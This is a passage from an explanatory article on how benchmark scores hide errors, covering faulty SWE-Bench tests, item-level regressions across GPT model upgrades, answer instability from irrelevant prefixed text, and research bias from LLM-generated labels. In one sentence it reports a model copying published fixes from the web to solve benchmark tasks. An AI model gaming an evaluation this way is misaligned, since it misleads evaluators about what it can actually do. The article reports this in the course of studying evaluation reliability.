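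| Miscellaneous | 21 | Unclear |

The table probably undercounts tasks with loose tests, because it lists each task once, under the fault its main repair addressed. A task with a missing requirement and tests that check only part of the request would appear only in the first row.

After the repairs, the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that many of the earlier failures were the benchmark's fault, but the rise in scores doesn't measure how often the tests had rejected correct work. Dan and colleagues also removed 89 tasks and added information to many others, which raises scores. They cut off internet access because one model had copied published fixes from the web on 351 of the tasks it solved. That change lowers scores, since only 237 of those solutions held up without access.

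A complete count of faulty tasks can't give the net error either. Loose tests cause a false pass only when a model submits an incorrect patch that they miss, and strict tests cause a false fail only when a model submits a correct patch that they reject. As models improve, the same faulty tests will therefore tend to produce more false fails and fewer false passes, just as the AI grader in the earlier example overrated weak models and underrated strong ones. Measuring the net error requires judging individual patches.

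### Datacurve's random sample

In May 2026, the AI data company Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten configurations of leading models three times on each task, for a total of 900 trials. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem, regardless of the test results. Because the sample included both passes and fails, the audit could find both good patches that the tests rejected and bad patches that they accepted.

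VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the tests accepted wrong patches at a rate of 8.5% and rejected correct ones at a rate of 24%. This suggests that the tests passed 8.5% of the wrong patches and failed 24% of the correct ones, which would give a specificity of 91.5% and a sensitivity of 76%. Datacurve rounds the figures to 8% false positives and 25% false negatives on its own site, where it doesn't say what they are percentages of.

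The figures could instead be shares of all 900 trials, and the numbers alone don't show which reading is right. If they are shares of all trials, the net and gross error follow directly:

- net error = 8.5% − 24.0% = −15.5%
- gross error = 8.5% + 24.0% = 32.5%

The tests would then have been wrong on nearly a third of the trials, but the score would have been too low by only about half that much, because 17 points of error cancelled out.

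If the figures are the share of wrong patches accepted and the share of right patches rejected, the result depends on how many patches were right. If half were right, the net error would be 4.25% − 12% = −7.75% and the gross error would be 16.25%. The score would still be too low unless fewer than about 26% of the patches were right.

Mistaking shares of all trials for error rates would make the tests look much better than they are. Suppose the figures are shares of all trials and the tests passed half of the trials:

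| | Judge: solved | Judge: not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests: pass** | 41.5% | 8.5% | 50% |
| **Tests: fail** | 24.0% | 26.0% | 50% |
| **Total** | 65.5% | 34.5% | 100% |

The tests would then have failed 37% of the correct patches (24.0/65.5) and passed 25% of the incorrect ones (8.5/34.5). Using a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 91.5% in the Rogan–Gladen correction would greatly overstate the tests' accuracy.

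The net error is also less certain than it would be if the 900 trials were independent. All 30 trials on a task use the same tests, so if those tests require an unstated function name, most of the correct patches for that task will fail. In the extreme case, where every trial on a task has the same result, the 900 trials are equivalent to only 30 independent ones. For a net error of −15.5% and a gross error of 32.5%, the standard error is then √((0.325 − 0.155²)/30), or about 10 points, and the 95% interval is roughly −35% to +4%. The actual standard error is somewhere between 10 points and the 2 points that 900 independent trials would give.

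The reference judgements may also be wrong. If the judge was too generous, it accepted some bad patches that the tests had rightly failed, and Datacurve counted them as false fails. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, because it published the audit alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported only 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails.

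## Model upgrades that raise the score and break some answers

Gains and losses can also cancel without any grading mistakes when a new model replaces an old one. AI companies retire old models, so businesses whose software depends on one have to move to its successor. These businesses usually judge the new model by benchmark scores, which show only the net change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3, which was more accurate overall, answered "howler monkey".

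Researchers call it a negative flip when the old model gets an item right and the new one gets it wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Two copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore break about 5.2% of the answers and fix another 5.2%.

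New errors are especially harmful when people have learned where a system is reliable. In an experiment from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers could accept an AI's recommendation or pay to get the right answer. Halfway through, some workers got an updated AI that was 85% accurate instead of 80%. Those whose updated AI made new kinds of error did worse than workers who kept the old one.

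Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found negative flips, questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, across a standard set of language tasks. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, reduced them by up to 40% by training the new model to imitate the old one wherever the new model's prediction was wrong. Customers of a commercial model can't retrain it this way. They could send risky questions back to the old model while it remains available, but Sheng and Lu found no single signal that predicted the broken answers in every task and update they studied.

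Published rates of negative flips aren't always comparable. Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by the total number of items, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of items the old model got right. If the old model was 60% accurate, a rate of 6% by the first method is 10% by the second.

### What one run per model can't show

A single negative flip may come from variation between runs rather than from the upgrade. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 four times on the same 200 multiple-choice questions about a scientific simulator, and the model got 118 of them (59%) right in some runs and wrong in others.

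Fisher's exact test measures how unlikely a difference between two sets of runs would be if nothing had changed. Suppose the old model passes an item in 45 of 50 runs and the new one in 30 of 50. The p-value is the probability that randomly dividing the combined 75 passes and 25 fails into two groups of 50 would give a split at least this uneven. Here it is about 0.001.

With K runs per model, the most extreme result possible is that one model always passes and the other always fails. Its p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose K runs out of 2K:

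| Runs per model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallest possible p-value** | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.00001 |

If each model runs only once, and one passes while the other fails, randomly reassigning those two results between the models always gives an equally uneven split. The p-value is therefore 1, and the test can never detect a change.

### Fifty runs per item

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times on each of 900 items. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench, a test of following instructions. Xu and Wu changed only the model's name between requests, as a customer might when upgrading.

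For each pair of models and each benchmark, they then classified every item:

1. They applied Fisher's exact test to the item's two sets of 50 runs.
2. They controlled the false-discovery rate at 5%, because testing hundreds of items at the usual 5% level would flag many by chance. The method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 5% × k/n, where n is the number of items. It finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that item and every item ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the flagged items should be false alarms.
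3. They required the pass rate to shift by at least 20 percentage points. A flagged item that met this requirement counted as reliably better or reliably worse.
4. They counted an item as practically unchanged if the 95% confidence interval for its shift lay entirely within 20 points of zero. They classed the rest as inconclusive.

The significance test filters out more items than the 20-point minimum does. In the IFBench comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 65 items passed the test, and the minimum removed only six of them. An item with a pass rate near 50%, where runs vary most, had to shift by about 28 points to pass the test, so many smaller changes must be among the inconclusive items.

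To see how many changes chance alone would produce, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 runs, randomly relabelled 50 as "old" and 50 as "new", and repeated the classification. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison. In every comparison, at least 95% of the relabellings produced no changed items.

That result is expected. When no item has changed, any flagged item is a false discovery, and the method in step 2 should flag any items at all in at most 5% of the shuffles. The check shows that the procedure works as intended, but it doesn't prove that every change is real. At the permitted false discovery rate of 5%, about 23 of the 457 reliable changes that Xu and Wu found could be false alarms.

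### Nine comparisons

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Net change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically unchanged | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
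| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

In every comparison, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, but 34 of the 300 prompts got reliably better and 25 got reliably worse. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the score fell by 2.0 points, while 32 prompts got better and 40 got worse. A customer who looked only at the scores would miss that about a fifth of the prompts changed in the first comparison and about a quarter in the second.

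The net change is the average shift in pass rate over all items. It can differ from the share of better items minus the share of worse ones because it depends on how far each item moved and includes shifts too small to classify. A reliably worse item may still pass most of the time, for example if its pass rate dropped from 95% to 65%.

An upgrade can also undo changes from the previous one. On Omni-MATH, results changed reliably on 23 of the 100 problems from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24 from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Only 15 problems differed reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because the second upgrade reversed some of the first one's effects.

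Xu and Wu then drew one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model, to see what an ordinary single-run evaluation would have shown. Such an evaluation could not have established any of the 457 reliable changes. The single runs flipped in the right direction for 207 of them, showed no flip for 232, and flipped the wrong way for 18. Of the 396 flips that appeared, only 52% matched a reliable change in the same direction, and 51 were on items that were practically unchanged.

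The net change was unreliable too. On IFBench, the single runs showed 42 gains and 19 losses from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a net gain of 7.7 points. That gain was significant by McNemar's test but was four times the figure from 50 runs.

### A loss that depends on the scoring rule

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which combines ordinary requests with constraints that a program can check, such as writing two statements for every question. The program gives both a strict and a loose score, following the earlier benchmark IFEval.

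Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval's strict and loose scores in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. In their example, a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks stop it from matching, and the strict check fails the response. The loose check also tries versions with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and passes the response if any version meets the constraint.

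Xu and Wu used the strict score for the table of nine comparisons. Adding the gaps they report between the two scores gives the loose ones:

| Model | Strict score | Loose score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% | 9.0 |

Sol scores 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. Compared with GPT-5.4, it scores 2.0 points lower under strict scoring and about 0.7 points higher under loose scoring. Nearly all of Sol's apparent decline therefore comes from responses that pass only the loose check.

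Zhou and colleagues introduced loose scoring to reduce false fails but warned that it probably adds false passes. For example, a response that exceeds a word limit can pass once the program deletes its first line. The wider gap for Sol could mean that the strict check wrongly failed more of its responses or that the loose check wrongly passed more, and only reading the responses would show which.

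Whether a change matters also depends on who uses the output. A person reading an email may not care about bold text, but stray text can break a program that expects an exact format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models, found that some of the models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only.

Xu and Wu classified items only by their strict scores, so the 0.04-point difference between the loose scores of GPT-5.5 and Sol could also hide gains and losses on individual prompts.

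### An earlier study of smaller models

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) had already compared two pairs of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the score rose 1.6 points, and results changed reliably on 21% of the questions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the score rose 2.8 points, and results changed reliably on 28%. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 got worse at law.

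The 21% figure for Llama is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting counts. That percentage corresponds to 426 changed items, but other figures in the paper add up to 591, or 30%.

Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in an item's pass rate by a standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result is beyond ±1.96. But Cacioli used the same standard error for every item in a model pair, and it is too small for items with pass rates near 50%. Under the published cut-offs, a shift of two runs in ten counts as reliable. An item that both models had a 50% chance of passing would shift at least that much about half the time.

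This probably matters less for Qwen, whose answers varied little between runs. Half of its reliably changed items moved by 90 points or more, which chance could hardly explain.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels, but in blocks, apparently swapping an item's ten old runs with its ten new ones. A swap reverses the direction of a change but keeps its size, so it can test whether gains outnumber losses but not how many changes are noise. If the directions were random, about 280 of Qwen's 560 changed items would be losses, with no more than 299 losses in 95% of shuffles. Cacioli reports the same limit of 299, and the 254 observed losses fall below it. Xu and Wu's shuffle mixes individual runs, which removes any real difference between the models, so it can show how many changes chance alone would produce.

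For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the ten-run results with a single run of each model in which it always picked its most probable next word. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). They also flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of these (25%) had not changed reliably. Those 83 false flags are about 5% of the roughly 1,570 items without a reliable change, although Cacioli's paper and Xu and Wu's both say that 25% of unchanged items were falsely flagged.

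### How far the results carry over

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with room for change. They screened 11 candidates by running the three models ten times on 30 items from each benchmark and counted the items that at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time. These made up 43% of the SuperGPQA sample, 70% of Omni-MATH and 57% of IFBench, but only 27% of IFEval and 7% of MMLU-Pro.

On all three chosen benchmarks, the share of items that changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was about a third of the share with intermediate pass rates. If that ratio held for MMLU-Pro, only about 2% of its items would have changed reliably. Yet Cacioli found changes in 21–28% of MMLU-Pro items with much weaker models. The share of changed items therefore depends on how hard the test is for the models being compared and is not a general property of upgrades.

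Running the same items more often can't show what would happen on other items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the two sources of uncertainty in a score from N items with R runs each:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average run-to-run variance / R) / N

More runs shrink only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that comparing two models on the same items can reduce the first term, since the same items tend to be hard for both. But the first term remains if the upgrade's effect varies across items. Suppose the 20% of IFBench prompts that changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 moved up or down by 40 points on average and the rest didn't move. The standard error of the net change would be about one point, even with unlimited runs. A measured gain of 1.9 points would then be compatible with anything from no gain to a gain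 of about four points on similar prompts outside the benchmark.

A newer model can beat its predecessor on public benchmarks and still do worse on a company's own tasks. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (2026) reports five runs each on 711 simulated business tasks, such as issuing refunds and updating customer records. Sol, a GPT-5.6 model, scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, although it beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents. Across four such comparisons, covering two GPT-5.6 models at two effort levels, Toloka counted 123 cases in which a task went from at least four passes in five with GPT-5.5 to at most one with GPT-5.6, and 30 cases of the reverse. In one failure, the model correctly calculated a refund of $662 and then issued $697.

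Both studies tested their models at different times, a weakness that more runs can't fix. Xu and Wu queried the three models one after another over two weeks, and Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May but GPT-5.6 in July. A company can change the system that serves a model without changing the model's name, and OpenAI notes in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that scores for its older models may differ slightly from those it published before. If the service changed between one model's runs and the next, the effect would look like a difference between models, and shuffling the labels would not reveal it. Alternating requests between the models would have exposed them all to the same changes in the service.

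## Irrelevant text that changes answers but not accuracy

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless text before benchmark questions, then compared each model's answers with and without it. The text consisted of invented words such as "grfogdm" and "fibbxao". Average accuracy usually barely changed, but the models did much worse on some questions and much better on others.

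The experiment tested eight models on four benchmarks. It used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 20 times without the irrelevant text and 20 times with it.

GPT-5.4 correctly computed 22 / 2 + 9 as 20 in a run without the irrelevant text. In a run with the text, it added 11 and 9 and got 19. Another question asked which of ten vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the text, but correctly chose E with it.

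### Three measures of change

Let s_i0 be the share of runs without the text in which the model gets question i right, and s_ic the share with it. The change on that question is Δ_i = s_ic − s_i0. Zhang and colleagues summarise the changes over N questions in three ways:

- The mean change, (1/N) Σ Δ_i, is the difference between the two accuracy scores.
- Instability, (1/N) Σ |Δ_i|, is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.
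- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. It equals −(1/m) Σ Δ_i over the m questions with the lowest Δ_i, where m is N/10 rounded up.

With only one run per condition, the first two are the net and gross change.

Here is an example with five questions:

| Question | Pass rate without text | Pass rate with text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | −40 |
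| 2 | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** | **0** |

The mean change is zero, but instability is (40 + 25 + 15)/5, or 16 points. A tenth of five questions rounds up to one, so the worst-tail degradation is the 40 points lost on question 1.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) splits instability into an average gain and an average loss, here 8 points each. Reynolds also points out that none of the three measures can detect an error that occurs in both conditions. For example, the model gets question 5 wrong 80% of the time with or without the text, so that question adds nothing to any of them.

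### What chance alone would produce

Chance gains and losses tend to cancel in the mean change, but not in instability, because an absolute value is never negative. Suppose the text has no effect and the model passes a question with probability r. The difference between two pass rates, each from 20 runs, then has a standard deviation of √(2r(1 − r)/20), which is 15.8 points when r is 0.5. This difference is approximately normal and centred on zero, so its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Chance alone should therefore produce an average absolute change of about 12.6 points on this question.

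Worst-tail degradation also selects questions that did worst by chance. In the earlier benchmark of 100 questions, 80 always come out the same way and 20 are coin flips. With 20 runs per condition and no real effect, instability would be about 2.5 points. The worst-hit tenth would be the ten coin-flip questions that happened to do worst, and their average loss would be about 12 points.

To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used resampling to build 1,000 artificial experiments in which the text had no effect, much as Xu and Wu shuffled version labels. They then subtracted the instability and worst-tail degradation that chance produced. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, chance produced 2.2 points of instability and 11.0 points of worst-tail degradation, close to the values in the coin-flip example.

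Subtracting the whole 12.6-point floor probably removes too much. If the text really lowers the model's score on a question by 50 points, chance will make the measured loss larger about as often as smaller, so the average measured loss will still be about 50 without any correction. As long as chance variation is similar in both conditions, the corrected figures will be too low on average.

In the split-sample check, which avoids subtraction, Zhang and colleagues randomly divided each question's runs in half, used one half to find the worst-hit tenth of questions, and measured the loss on those questions in the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits. A question that did badly in the first half only by chance is no more likely than any other to do badly in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the loss was entirely above zero for all 32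 combinations of model and benchmark.

Reynolds notes that this check measures the loss on the tenth of questions that a noisy ranking placed worst. The loss on the true worst tenth can only be larger.

Effects are harder to detect when evaluators run each condition only once. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias audits for clinical AI agents, shows that a shift of δ in the probability of an answer raises the expected share of changed answers by only δ² above the chance rate, averaged over the two conditions. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds one percentage point, so a rate no higher than chance is not evidence that nothing changed.

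The floor is also an estimate. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tests ways of running models more cheaply, compared three restarts of the same system. Between 0.74% and 1.83% of items differed, depending on the pair, so a floor based on one pair could be more than twice as high as one based on another.

### How much cancelled

The clearest cancellation was GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Its mean change was 0.0 points, but after correction its instability was 4.3 points and its worst-tail degradation was 19.7. In the table below, each calculation subtracts the chance floor from the measured value, in points:

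| Model and benchmark | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 | 20.6 − 10.6 = 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 6.5 − 2.2 = 4.3 | 30.7 − 11.0 = 19.7 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 10.2 − 1.8 = 8.4 | 56.5 − 9.2 = 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 16.4 − 2.8 = 13.6 | 34.0 − 12.4 = 21.6 | 27.3 |

The split-sample estimates in the last column are all somewhat higher than the corrected ones, as we would expect if subtraction removes too much.

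GPT-4.1's losses were also concentrated in a small share of the questions. Before correction, its gains and losses each averaged 3.25 points over all questions. The 50 worst-hit questions, a tenth of the total, lost 30.7 points on average, which accounts for 3.07 points of the measured 3.25-point loss.

GPT-5.5 was the most stable model on MMLU-Pro, and its score rose by only 0.3 points. Mistral Large 3 was the least stable, and its gains only partly offset its losses. Losses in its worst-hit tenth account for at least 5.65 of its 10.2 points of measured instability, so its gains were at most 4.55 points and its accuracy must have fallen by at least 1.1 points.

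Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points with the meaningless text, the net result of measured gains of about 12.5 points and losses of about 4. But after correction for chance, its accuracy fell by about 22 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs often lower accuracy even when they contain little or no distracting material, but that a Gemini model's score on school mathematics problems improved by 8.6% with 30,000 added tokens.

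Reynolds reanalysed all 32 comparisons and found that the median size of the mean change was 0.68 points, while the median instability was 6.78 points. The instability figure includes chance variation, which somewhat inflates this tenfold gap. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA alone, the floors ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points. Reynolds also warns against treating the comparisons as 32 independent replications, since they reuse the same questions and some of the models are related.

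Zhang and colleagues avoided run-to-run noise with smaller models that they ran themselves. Instead of sampling answers, they read the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They placed 1,000 tokens of meaningless text before 500 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. For the version of Gemma 4 12B that Google had trained to follow instructions, the mean change was −0.1 points, but instability was 8.4 and worst-tail degradation was 40.7. The version without that training was less accurate (58.5% rather than 78.5%) but more stable, with an instability of 6.7 and a worst-tail degradation of 24.5.

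### Which questions change

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain the lack of correlation, because when Zhang and colleagues compared two halves of the same model's runs, the changes had an average correlation of 0.73. An evaluator therefore can't identify the fragile questions with one model and expect the same questions to be fragile for another.

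A model's uncertainty partly predicts how much its pass rate will change, but not in which direction. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as r(1 − r), where r is the model's pass rate on a question, so it is highest when the model passes half the time. This measure had a correlation of 0.21 with the squared change, about half the highest value they could have expected given the noise, and a correlation near zero with the signed change.

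A pass rate of 50% can move more easily than one of 99%, which could by itself create a correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating a shift that multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. The correlation in those simulations was only between −0.02 and 0.04.

Even ten tokens of irrelevant text caused some instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer text also affected different questions than shorter text did. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

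Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. The mean change was 0.0 points with and without this instruction, so the accuracy scores alone would not have shown the improvement. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low also sharply reduced both measures, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

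### Real text, longer reasoning and the grader

Because people rarely put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of a question, Zhang and colleagues also tried random real words, web pages and a series of unrelated questions with answers. All of these also made answers unstable. The different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

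Real text can also lower average accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics and GPQA questions. They tested five models that reason at length before answering, whereas Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used little or no reasoning. Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest drop was for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, from 78.3% to 57.6%, while its reasoning shrank from about 10,800 tokens to 3,700. In the tenth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% on GPQA with and without the passages.

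The model and the way the prompt presents the text can also affect whether the changes cancel. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence or so of unrelated encyclopedia text to yes/no questions about images. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling could not cause changes. On 4,525 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 76.4% of the time with or without the text, although 7.6% of its answers changed. Since each question had only two possible answers, roughly 170 answers went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right.

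On the same questions, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 62.4% when the prompt said the text might be a caption for the image. The model changed 30.0% of its answers, and the share of "yes" answers fell by 29.9 points, so nearly every change was from "yes" to "no". About 5% of all answers became right and 25% became wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that answers changed most often where a model only weakly preferred one answer to the other.

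Grading could also have introduced errors in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who used a language model to extract each final answer and compare it with the correct one. In the arithmetic example without the text, GPT-5.4 first gave the wrong option, 19, and then corrected it to 20. A grader that used the first option given would have marked both responses wrong and found no change. Random grading mistakes would mostly be part of the chance floor, but mistakes that depend on how a model words its answers could look like an effect of the text. GPT-4.1's wording did change, since its responses were slightly longer with the text on all four benchmarks.

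Newer models still answer some simple questions inconsistently, even without irrelevant text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. But on average, they had only an 85.8% chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

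## Models with equal scores that lead research to different results

Two models can also reach the same score with different answers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared many models' answers to 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and 448 GPQA questions. Models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16–66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–65% of the GPQA questions. Among the most accurate models (above 60%), the ranges were 16–38% and 17–32%.

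Two models disagree here whenever they give different answers, even if both are wrong, so the earlier bounds on pass/fail disagreement don't apply directly. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, including 60 that both get right. Each model is then right alone on 10 questions, and both are wrong on the remaining 20. If they choose different wrong options on 8 of those 20, they disagree on 28 questions, but their pass/fail results differ on only 20.

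Yang and Wang conclude that models that each answer 70% of questions correctly get different questions right. Their measure, how often two models' answers differ, can't establish this alone. Two models could be right on the same 70% of questions and disagree on the other 30% by giving different wrong answers. If they disagree on 38%, though, one model must be right and the other wrong on at least 16% of the questions. The true share is likely higher, because that minimum assumes the models give different answers whenever both are wrong, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that they often choose the same wrong option.

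The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the disagreement. Yang and Wang attribute it to systematic differences between models. But some of the disagreement may involve answers that were only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and a small change in the prompt could reverse those answers.

### How balanced errors create a false difference

These disagreements matter to researchers who use language models to label texts and then compare groups. Suppose a model reads the medical notes of 1,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug, and labels whether each patient's notes mention a side effect. In both groups, the notes of 40% of patients actually mention one. A false positive is a case where the model wrongly reports a mention, and a false negative is a case where it misses one.

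| | Patients | True side effects | False positives | False negatives | Labelled as side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New drug** | 500 | 200 (40%) | 40 | 10 | 230 (46%) |
| **Old drug** | 500 | 200 (40%) | 10 | 40 | 170 (34%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 50 | 50 | 400 (40%) |

The labels are 90% accurate and the overall rate is exactly right, but the labels show a 12-point difference between the drugs where none exists. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the difference would look highly significant. Another model with the same accuracy and the opposite pattern of errors would make the new drug look 12 points safer.

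Let e be the label minus the truth for each patient (+1, −1 or 0, as for pass/fail items earlier). Then

estimated difference = true difference + (average e in one group − average e in the other)

The average of e within a group is that group's net error, here +6% for the new drug and −6% for the old one. These average to an overall net error of zero, but the bias depends on the gap between them. In a simple regression on any variable x, the slope is off by the covariance of x and e divided by the variance of x.

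High accuracy limits this bias but doesn't remove it. The estimated difference between two groups can still be wrong by up to 10 percentage points when labels are 95% accurate in each group. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, proves more generally that labels close to the truth everywhere can still produce meaningful errors in estimates.

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the errors can't create a difference between the groups. They only shrink the true difference, multiplying it by Youden's J, as they do when an AI grader compares two models.

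Yang and Wang show both kinds of bias in a simulation of 10,000 patients. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale, so it multiplies the odds of a side effect by about 2.7.

| Simulated errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

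The least accurate labels gave the estimate closest to the truth. The two more accurate sets contain only false negatives, so they also make the overall rate about six points too low. A researcher could detect that by comparing the overall rate with the rate in a human-labelled sample, but would find nothing wrong if they did the same in the 1,000-patient example.

### Two published studies with new labels

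Yang and Wang then had eight models label the texts from two published studies and reran the original analyses.

The first study (James Kim and colleagues, 2021) was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools. Based on trained people's scores of the pupils' argumentative essays, the programme had an effect of 0.44 on social studies essays. With the models' scores, the effect was always positive and statistically significant, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. On science essays, it ranged from 0.11 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.22 with Gemma-3-27B.

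Agreement with the human scores did not predict which model would come closest to the original result. Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73), but they gave a smaller effect than scores from Gemma-3-27B, which had a correlation of 0.65. Yang and Wang suggest that a model could agree well with people overall and still mark down essays from pupils who took part in the programme.

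The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), examined economic news on Russian state television. Crowd workers had labelled whether each news fragment attributed events to Russian officials. Good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to them, which supported the theory that state media credit officials with successes and blame outsiders for failures. Labels from gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B led to the same conclusion, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B linked officials more often to bad news than to good.

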